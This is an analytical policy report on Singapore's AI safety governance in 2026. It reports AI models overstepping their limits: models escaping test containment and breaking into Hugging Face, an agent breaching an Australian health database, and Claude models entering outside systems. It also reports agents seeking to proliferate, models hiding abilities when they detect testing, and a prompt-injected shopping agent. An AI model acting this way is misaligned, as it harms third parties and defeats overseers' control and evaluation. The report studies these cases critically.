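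At a panel with Yoshua Bengio, the moderator asked how to turn safety science into tools that people can use. Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, compared AI to aviation, saying that Singapore builds no aircraft but could not run an air hub without caring how others build and maintain them. She also compared AI users to a family that buys a couch from IKEA and relies on the company's promise that it has tested the couch, for example with 25,000 jumps. She said it is "quite unreasonable" to expect users of AI to impose safety conditions themselves, because they have no power over what companies sell them.

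This is a better argument for binding rules than any she made in 2024. If users can't protect themselves, someone else has to, and aviation safety does not depend on voluntary inspections. Teo accepted that policymakers must decide where to make requirements mandatory and where industry could act without them. She mentioned insurance schemes and incentives for model developers, which she had discussed in Davos, but saw "no easy landing point just yet".

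She objected mainly to badly aimed rules, which could slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise" of protection. As an example of a well-aimed rule, she cited a law from the previous year that requires online services to remove harmful images once notified, whether or not they made the images. But like the laws she cited in 2024, it applies only after the harm has begun.

She wanted cooperation in Southeast Asia to begin with "near and present dangers", above all abusive images and cyberattacks. Her counterparts hear about these from their voters, and she feared that a more theoretical discussion would lose their attention. She added that AI can be a threat, a target of attack and a tool of defence, and that few people had thought about it as a target. These are sensible places to start, though this leaves rarer and more severe dangers for later.

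When an audience member asked about digital sovereignty, Teo said that keeping all AI within a country's own borders gives "a false sense of security". She said this was not achievable and that trying would cut many countries off from the most sophisticated applications. At a United Nations session the same day, she asked for evaluation methods that work under different national rules, and for help for countries without large research communities to engage with the evidence (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*). She said Singapore was working on safety benchmarks with its neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. She also cited a $1 billion national plan for AI research that includes responsible AI, but did not say how much would go to safety.

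### Mythos and the question of access

Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, soon made the cyber risk more urgent. Four members of Parliament filed questions about such models, and the ministry answered them orally on 5 May 2026. Teo later told an audience that "we answered the question", but Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, gave the oral answer, according to a 5 August reply by MDDI (2026).

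Tan said that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. According to the text published by MDDI (2026), the government could not test the model and relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies. Tan called Mythos part of "a continuum rather than a step change". He said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable abilities and that open-source models would probably match them within months. He added that AI could now find vulnerabilities in hours, or even minutes, that had once taken expert teams weeks to find, so attackers could move faster than organisations usually patch their systems.

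The Cyber Security Agency was to write that day to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure, such as the computer systems behind essential services, and tell them to review their defences. The agency can also issue and enforce directions under the Cybersecurity Act, so the government already had binding powers in this field. Tan described these as powers over the owners of vulnerable systems and mentioned none over the developers of AI models that can attack those systems.

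Saktiandi Supaat had asked what early-warning indicators or triggers the government was developing. Tan listed contacts with technology companies, monitoring of the vulnerabilities attackers were exploiting, and scans for exposed systems. These may help the government notice a threat early, but he did not name a level of danger at which it would have to act.

Tan also said that the government had not yet seen fully autonomous agents run a whole attack campaign, but that this was "a matter of time". In August Lee Hui Ying asked about reports that OpenAI models had carried out cyberattacks autonomously. The ministry referred her to Tan's answer from three months earlier, which did not include the government's view of the new reports.

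### The speech of 18 May

Teo opened the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, the successor to the April 2025 conference, on 18 May 2026. Her speech (Teo 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*) began with Singapore's ambition to become an AI hub. She said the country cannot outspend larger rivals, so it will compete by offering "an environment of trust", which makes safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She said a company choosing where to put a research centre should consider whether the local AI ecosystem is stable and well governed, and that governments will look for partners that are both capable and responsible.

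In 2024 Teo had argued that governance sustains innovation, and now she presented it as a reason to invest in Singapore. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, which have a lot to lose if their systems fail, but she named no company that had come for this reason. Customers also pay mainly for safety they want for themselves. A bank will pay to learn whether its chatbot leaks account details, but it has much less reason to pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

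She then set out four concerns. The first was trust: fakes that are cheap to make help scammers, and over time people may doubt everything they see online. The second was cybersecurity, with Mythos as her example. The third was work, especially for mid-career professionals and for young people looking for a first job. The fourth was dependence on a few companies and countries. Governments may be unable to inspect the systems they rely on, or to learn how "access and usage rights were even decided", a problem Singapore had with Mythos.

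Teo brought up loss of control while discussing cybersecurity. She said that experts were raising it and that studies already suggested some agents "seek to proliferate their existence at the expense of everything else". In December 2023 she had said that agents could turn against human interests. Now she pointed to research, although she named no study and spent only two sentences on the subject. She did not mention biological weapons.

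Her plans for Singapore included training workers, teaching people to recognise fakes and working with like-minded countries. She spoke most bluntly about expertise inside government, saying that if officials lack the technical understanding to ask the right questions, "we are sunk", because they can't judge whether a level of risk is acceptable.

Teo asked developers to accept that they no longer make "ordinary consumer products" and to stop treating safety as an afterthought. She also wanted them to explain what their systems can do, where they fail and what safeguards they have. She asked researchers to make AI easier to test, monitor and control. She asked the whole field to give smaller countries a say in decisions that affect them. In return, she offered Singapore as a place to test AI in real conditions.

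These were all requests, with no deadline and no consequence for companies that ignored them. The request for transparency mattered most to the government, which had just told Parliament that it was assessing Mythos from the outside.

### Accrediting the testers

Teo's most concrete announcement was a scheme, run by the AI Verify Foundation, to accredit private firms that test AI. She said companies want to test their systems but ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" Participants in the 2025 assurance pilot had asked for accreditation. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) says they did so because nobody had clearly defined what a qualified AI testing firm was.

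The scheme accredits testing firms and does not certify the AI systems they test. A firm must show, against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit, that it can perform the tests it sells. It must also be financially sound, have the capacity to do the work and commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) records that six firms, including PwC and Resaro, had shown interest by May. The foundation has since launched the scheme and announced the first accredited firms.

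This should help a hospital or retailer avoid an incompetent tester. But the foundation cautions that an assessment does not guarantee that a system is safe. It covers a defined set of risks at one moment, not later updates, and it excludes emergent risks and those from connecting the system to other companies' software. These are among the most important risks for agents, and Low had asked about emergent behaviour in particular. The scheme also does not require anyone to hire a tester, so the careless companies that most need one can go without.

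### The scientists' update

More than 100 participants from 13 countries attended the exchange and worked on an updated Singapore Consensus. Roy Choudhury (2026) reported in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* that IMDA organised the event with support from the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Two days later, Teo said the scientists had "just updated" the Consensus, but the finished text is dated July.

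*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds societal resilience to the three research areas of 2025. The scientists who wrote it added this area because misuse and malfunctions had increased and prevention had not been enough. This research includes monitoring agents across the wider AI ecosystem, reporting incidents and patching critical software faster. It matters especially for open-weight models, which the scientists estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. After release, nobody can recall these models, and users can remove their safeguards.

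The scientists are more alarmed than Teo or Tan. They write that new models have abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Such a sudden rise is hard to reconcile with Tan's "continuum", although he was right that other models would catch up. The scientists also think a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years".

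The scientists explain that testing for loss-of-control risks is becoming less reliable because some models can tell when they are being tested, and may then hide dangerous abilities or bad intentions. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so people may struggle to check whether the supervision works. The scientists want tests that still work on models that can detect testing, secure access for independent testers, and clear red lines. Singapore's scheme for accrediting testers addresses none of this directly, as it is meant for firms that test applications.

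A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Several, including minimal permissions, traceable identity and human oversight, match IMDA's framework. Others include being able to interrupt an agent and keeping multi-agent systems stable. The evidence is weakest for multi-agent systems, which IMDA was also unsure about.

The Consensus also directly challenges voluntary guidance. It says that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". Lee Wan Sie, an IMDA official, sat on the steering committee in an individual capacity. Teo had argued since 2024 that research would give future laws a firmer basis. If the Consensus is right, part of the problem is that developers don't use what research has already found.

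### Asking for a trigger

Teo addressed international rules on 20 May in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* (Teo, 2026), a speech mostly about adopting AI in industry. She called governance one of two critical enablers of the government's plans and said that internationally recognised rules will be important "but they will take time to form". Until then, Singapore would publish its expectations and adjust them based on what happened in practice. Her main example was the updated framework for agents.

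Sylvia Lim, a Member of Parliament, asked what would turn the framework for agents from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. She also asked how it could ensure human accountability if no rule requires companies to disclose that they use agents. On 6 May MDDI (2026) replied that under the framework, organisations should have people review high-stakes actions and should tell users when they are dealing with an agent. The ministry said that uses and safeguards were still evolving, so it would monitor them with sector regulators and adjust the framework as necessary. It did not say what would lead to enforceable standards.

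Alex Yeo raised regulation again in July. He quoted the updated national AI strategy, under which the government will "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and asked which risk factors or thresholds would decide this. MDDI (2026) replied on 7 July that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. If they prove inadequate and "a suitable response can be designed", the government will put one in place in good time. Yeo also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about employment, but the ministry did not commit to this.

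None of these replies specifies what would trigger binding rules. The reply to Yeo comes closest, with three factors and two conditions for acting, but it does not say how much harm would be enough, who would judge existing measures inadequate or when. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a threshold based on today's agents could soon be out of date. The ministry also said that voluntary sector guidelines give regulators useful feedback for later policies, and it could point to a law against manipulated content of election candidates to show that it legislates when it sees a specific problem. But a misleading video of a candidate is an easy harm to describe in advance, and it would be harder to legislate for an agent that does serious damage in a way nobody had thought to prohibit.

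Teo described that difficulty herself two weeks later, at an IBM event on 21 July. She said that the errors, risks and safety issues of agents "are honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). She expected it to be "quite a long time" before anyone fully appreciated the problems that agents could cause, and said the government needed to learn from its partners' experience. In October her ministry had said that existing rules would largely do because these risks were similar to older ones. In July she said that they differ from the risks "we are used to", which weakens that explanation, and the government had not yet offered another.

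## Calls for stronger safeguards, September to December 2026

In July 2026, the month Teo called the risks of agents poorly understood, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The models had been trying to complete a task, and OpenAI had not intended the attack. In August, Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in September in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests.

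Governments were among the targets. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a health database in June. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but took weeks to tell the Australian authorities, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). The research firm Transluce then reported that agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website.

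In response, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 12 September that companies should slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. He thought that within six to twelve months agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the call, but President Donald Trump rejected it. Amodei's forecast may be wrong, but the escapes are firmer evidence because the companies were mostly reporting their own failures.

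### The aviation comparison

Teo joined the debate with a LinkedIn post on 17 September. She wrote that thousands of standards and regulations keep air passengers safe, including rules for how manufacturers build and service aircraft and how authorities manage airports and airspace. Airlines must also train their staff and apply the safeguards consistently. Without such assurance, she argued, neither passengers nor crew would board, and civil aviation would never have grown. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote, adding that the practical work had to begin now.

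Teo had used aviation in New Delhi in February to explain Singapore's interest in AI safety, and she now used it to describe what AI governance should eventually look like. She gave no date and did not say which parts should be binding.

She set Singapore three immediate tasks: developing ways to test and assure AI systems, getting better at evaluating advanced models, and giving organisations practical guidance. She cited the AI Safety Institute as part of this effort, alongside AI Verify and the governance frameworks. The second task fits the institute best, but it is demanding for a body whose published joint tests had used openly available models and covered mostly everyday harms.

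Aviation safety depends on institutions that AI mostly lacks. Countries agree on minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. A national authority must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can later ground the aircraft. After a serious accident, independent investigators work out what happened and publish their findings so that others can prevent a repeat.

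AI does not yet have settled testing standards. In February Cai Yinzhou, a member of Parliament, asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing". *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes a starter kit for testing agents that IMDA launched on 14 October, four weeks after Teo's post. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. An authority can't certify an agent as safe while the methods for testing it are this new. Singapore's accreditation scheme approves testers rather than AI systems, and no body investigates AI accidents the way aviation investigators examine air accidents.

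Other governments are not much further along. Britain has had an AI safety institute for longer than any other country, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the regulation of AI. The missing safeguards include statutory powers to get access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. An aviation regulator would regard most of these as basic.

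The comparison with aviation is also harder to apply because nobody can recall an open-weight model the way a regulator can ground an aircraft, and because people have not waited for assurance before using AI. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* (Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own index ranks Singapore second among 121 countries in use of Claude relative to population. If customers adopt AI before the safeguards exist, developers have less commercial reason to build them than Teo's account of aviation implies. That strengthens the case for making safeguards mandatory, as they eventually became in aviation.

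Teo does not appear to have endorsed a slowdown, in this post or later. She wrote that as AI grows more capable "its safeguards must keep pace", and that Singapore would build them alongside adoption. This requires the people developing safeguards to work faster. But she also wrote that safeguards need more research and testing, and that "this takes time". If capabilities keep improving quickly in the meantime, the gap between them and safeguards will grow unless something else changes, and she did not say what that would be. Singapore cannot slow American or Chinese developers, which may be one reason she did not address this.

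At a technology forum in New York on 22 September, held during the UN General Assembly, Teo said again that no country can deal with AI safety alone. She said Singapore should find useful projects with partners that have set up safety institutes, and closely watch uses where risks are imminent, according to AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026). Asked about competition between the United States and China, she said relying on a single platform or ecosystem would not be sustainable, so Singapore tries to stay connected to diverse sources of technology.

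### Several lines of defence

Teo was more specific in posts on Facebook and LinkedIn on 2 October. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) quotes her as writing, "No single safeguard will be enough." She wanted stronger cyberdefences, clear limits on what AI may do, appropriate human oversight, and the ability to test and monitor AI and to learn as it changes.

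Teo said the leading developers' safeguards are not sufficient because a criminal can avoid them by downloading an openly available model and running it privately, where misuse is also easier to hide. According to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026), these safeguards include content filters, checks on who is using a model, and testing before release. Teo concluded that Singapore had "no better alternative" than to strengthen its own defences. The Cyber Security Agency had told organisations to patch vulnerabilities and watch their networks for unusual behaviour, and it encouraged them to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Teo added that organisations could start with the AI tools they already had, even without access to the most advanced models.

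The argument about open models is sound, but it doesn't explain that summer's incidents. The models involved belonged to companies with strong safeguards and escaped while the companies were testing them, so nobody had to bypass a content filter or a user check. Preventing such escapes requires better containment inside the companies, which Singapore can neither inspect nor order. Cyberdefence helps in both situations, because a patched system is harder for a criminal or an escaped agent to enter.

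Teo then discussed agents that cause harm without anyone intending it, which can happen when an agent misunderstands an instruction or relies on false information. Her example was a shopping agent that reads malicious instructions on a website and then buys the wrong things or leaks personal details. She said safeguards and human oversight should become stronger as the potential impact of an action grows. She pointed to the framework for agents, which IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency and GovTech were trying out with Google and other companies.

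That rule works well for a payment or a deletion, where an organisation can judge the impact in advance. It is harder to apply when the impact is unexpected. OpenAI had set its models a task inside a test environment and had not planned for a break-in at another company. An organisation that uses this rule therefore also has to consider what an agent could reach if its containment failed.

In these posts, Teo gives testing a wider purpose than she did in her earlier speeches. She wrote that observing and evaluating powerful models provides "the essential evidence" for deciding which broader safeguards are needed and what limits to set, however people deploy the systems. She said Singapore would keep investing in capabilities such as the AI Safety Institute's, and would work with developers, researchers and outside testers. This extends her 2024 case for research before regulation to frontier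 models, though the quality of the evidence depends on how much access evaluators have to those models.

### The October reply

At least three members of Parliament asked about the risks of agents after the Australian breach, and Teo answered in writing on 6 October. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) has the fullest quotation from the reply. The ministry wrote that as AI becomes more capable of acting for people, "we must correspondingly introduce more robust safeguards". It added that the government must be clear about what AI may do, keep humans in control and accountable "where it matters", and improve its ability to understand new risks and respond to problems.

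Singapore was only continuing to study stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to AsiaOne's paraphrase and CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Neither article reports a definition of "high-risk", a deadline or a commitment to legislate. Elysia Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, quotes Teo calling for a "risk-based and multi-layered approach" that enables innovation while managing risks. In July the ministry had told Alex Yeo that it would act if existing measures proved inadequate. It does not appear to have said whether it thought the summer's incidents had shown them to be inadequate.

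Teo also said that no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent. The Australian government learned of the June breach only when OpenAI told it, so the absence of reports in Singapore could mean either that there were no attacks or that nobody had noticed them.

Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, answered in Parliament the next day. Despite Teo's remarks in July, he repeated the ministry's year-old phrase that the risks of agents are "extensions of existing challenges". Alex Yam asked whether AI developers must promptly notify local authorities of incidents. Tan replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility and fixing problems quickly, but he cited no rule requiring them to report incidents. He argued that Singapore "cannot just wait for other people to tell us", because attackers can also adapt public models. He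 added that operators of critical systems must protect themselves, and said the government would continue to review its rules on incident reporting.

Tan's local example was much more ordinary than the Australian breach. An employee of the food retailer Bee Cheng Hiang had used an AI-generated script to send emails, exposing the addresses of more than 95,000 customers. Existing data protection law covers such leaks, but does much less about a foreign company that finds its agent has entered a Singaporean system and waits weeks to tell anyone.

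### Proposals from her colleagues

Other members of the government went further than Teo on international rules. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that countries should "explore all options, including the idea of" a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions but leaves details to later agreements, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan had no draft text, so the headline *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) slightly overstates his position.

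Balakrishnan also said that AI may need an international institution. He gave as models the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology, but did not choose between them. A body like the ITU could help companies use the same methods to test their AI models, whereas one like the IAEA might need inspectors and access to developers' facilities.

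Balakrishnan named three sources of risk: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse by people who want biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and severe political and economic disruption. Teo had left biological weapons out of her main safety speeches. Balakrishnan was also more direct than Teo about calls to stop. "It is too late to call for a halt," he said, citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. A halt is more drastic than the slower pace Amodei had asked for, so Balakrishnan's remark does not show whether the government would support a slowdown.

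In the same week, Singapore joined a declaration on frontier AI led by Finland and Norway. Chee counts the European Union and 19 other countries as joining it, while AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) counts the European Commission and 21 other countries. According to Garekar, the declaration calls for binding international government oversight of frontier models in place of self-regulation by companies. AsiaOne describes a milder call for cooperation on safeguards and for keeping AI under human control. If Garekar is right, the government supported binding oversight of frontier developers about two weeks before it told Parliament that existing guidelines apply to agents. The two positions are compatible, since the domestic guidelines mostly address companies that deploy AI and the frontier developers are abroad,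 but together they mean that Singapore has backed stricter rules for others than it has yet written itself.

K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, discussed the delay in the Australian case at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore on 13 October. He had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and other companies, and his main request was for immediate transparency, because governments need to know in real time what has happened. He also asked for early warning of incidents. He acknowledged that countries are "all now dependent" on these companies. AsiaOne reports no penalty for companies that refuse.

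Asked whether advanced AI cybersecurity tools should be widely available, Shanmugam compared them to powerful weapon systems and said there were good reasons to control who gets them. A government that accepts this argument still has to secure access for itself, and in May Singapore had no access to Mythos. Shanmugam also announced a strengthened national command centre, which would help the Cyber Security Agency detect threats and coordinate responses, and a service due in 2027 that would block connections to known malicious sites.

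At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He made his own comparison with aviation, which learns from near misses as well as crashes. He said that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also run into serious failures. Many of these failures cause no harm and do not trigger existing reporting rules, but others could still learn from them.

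In the pilot, interested countries would first agree on categories of incidents and on what information to share, then test ways of exchanging it securely before considering anything wider. This would supply part of what Teo's comparison lacked, but an investigation needs more than reports. Air accident investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders. For an escaped agent, the equivalent evidence is in the developer's logs, and governments that share their own reports would not necessarily see those logs.

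### The agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

The government has also sought access to frontier models by agreement with companies. On 12 June, IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding to develop ways of testing models together, including how safely models work in different languages, and to exchange information on good practice and governance frameworks. They would also explore access to frontier models for safety testing, according to Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*.

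Microsoft was an unusual partner for that purpose. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is not a leading frontier developer, but noted that it has its own models and offers many others through its cloud service, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. That could make it easier to test models that are already on sale, but would not by itself let Singapore examine another company's model before release. IMDA saw value in such early access, arguing that it lets trusted partners strengthen their defences.

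Anthropic's agreement with Teo's ministry followed on 14 October, when the company opened its Singapore office. It provides for technical exchanges to evaluate the safety and security of Anthropic's models, and for cooperation on building skills and responsible adoption. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that after training a new model "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are", which is a good reason for outside testing. He said working with safety institutes, including Singapore's, was important for understanding the risks and benefits.

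Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models, though any organisation can apply to join the company's cyberverification programme. He also said that Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves the timing to the company. So neither agreement, as its parties have described it, guarantees that the institute can test a model before its public release. The technical exchanges might still teach the institute's staff a lot about how Anthropic tests its own models.

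The government has several interests in Anthropic. Koh reports that more than 1,500 officers at GovTech use the company's coding tool and that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for it in February 2026. No one has shown that these interests affect the ministry's judgment, but they are a reason to publish the results of any evaluation, because the ministry would be examining models whose sales profit the state.

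### November and early December

Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state in the ministry, was the next to speak on safeguards in Parliament. On 4 November Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry in which anyone dealing with an AI agent could check its identity and permissions. Lau supported the aim and said that confidence in an agent depends on knowing its identity, what it may do and who is accountable for it. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," she said, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

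She described several projects under way:

- The Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system with banks and AI companies that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keeps records that auditors can inspect.
- IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies whether the internet's domain name system, which matches names to addresses, could also identify agents.
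- GovTech is building an internal registry of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them.

The government will assess whether to create a national registry as industry standards develop. The projects would make it easier to trace a bank's agent that sends money to the wrong account. They would help less with an agent that has escaped from a developer's test, since it would have no reason to carry valid identification. A system that refuses unidentified agents could still keep some of them out. Lau also said that Singapore would use its chairmanship of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2027 to strengthen testing in the region, including through common tools for testing agents.

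Teo appears to have made no major statement on AI safety in November or the first days of December. On 17 November she spoke about another kind of dependence on foreign technology, after the United States introduced new restrictions on selling advanced chips to Singapore. She said legitimate businesses would keep "trusted access" to critical AI infrastructure, according to CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026).
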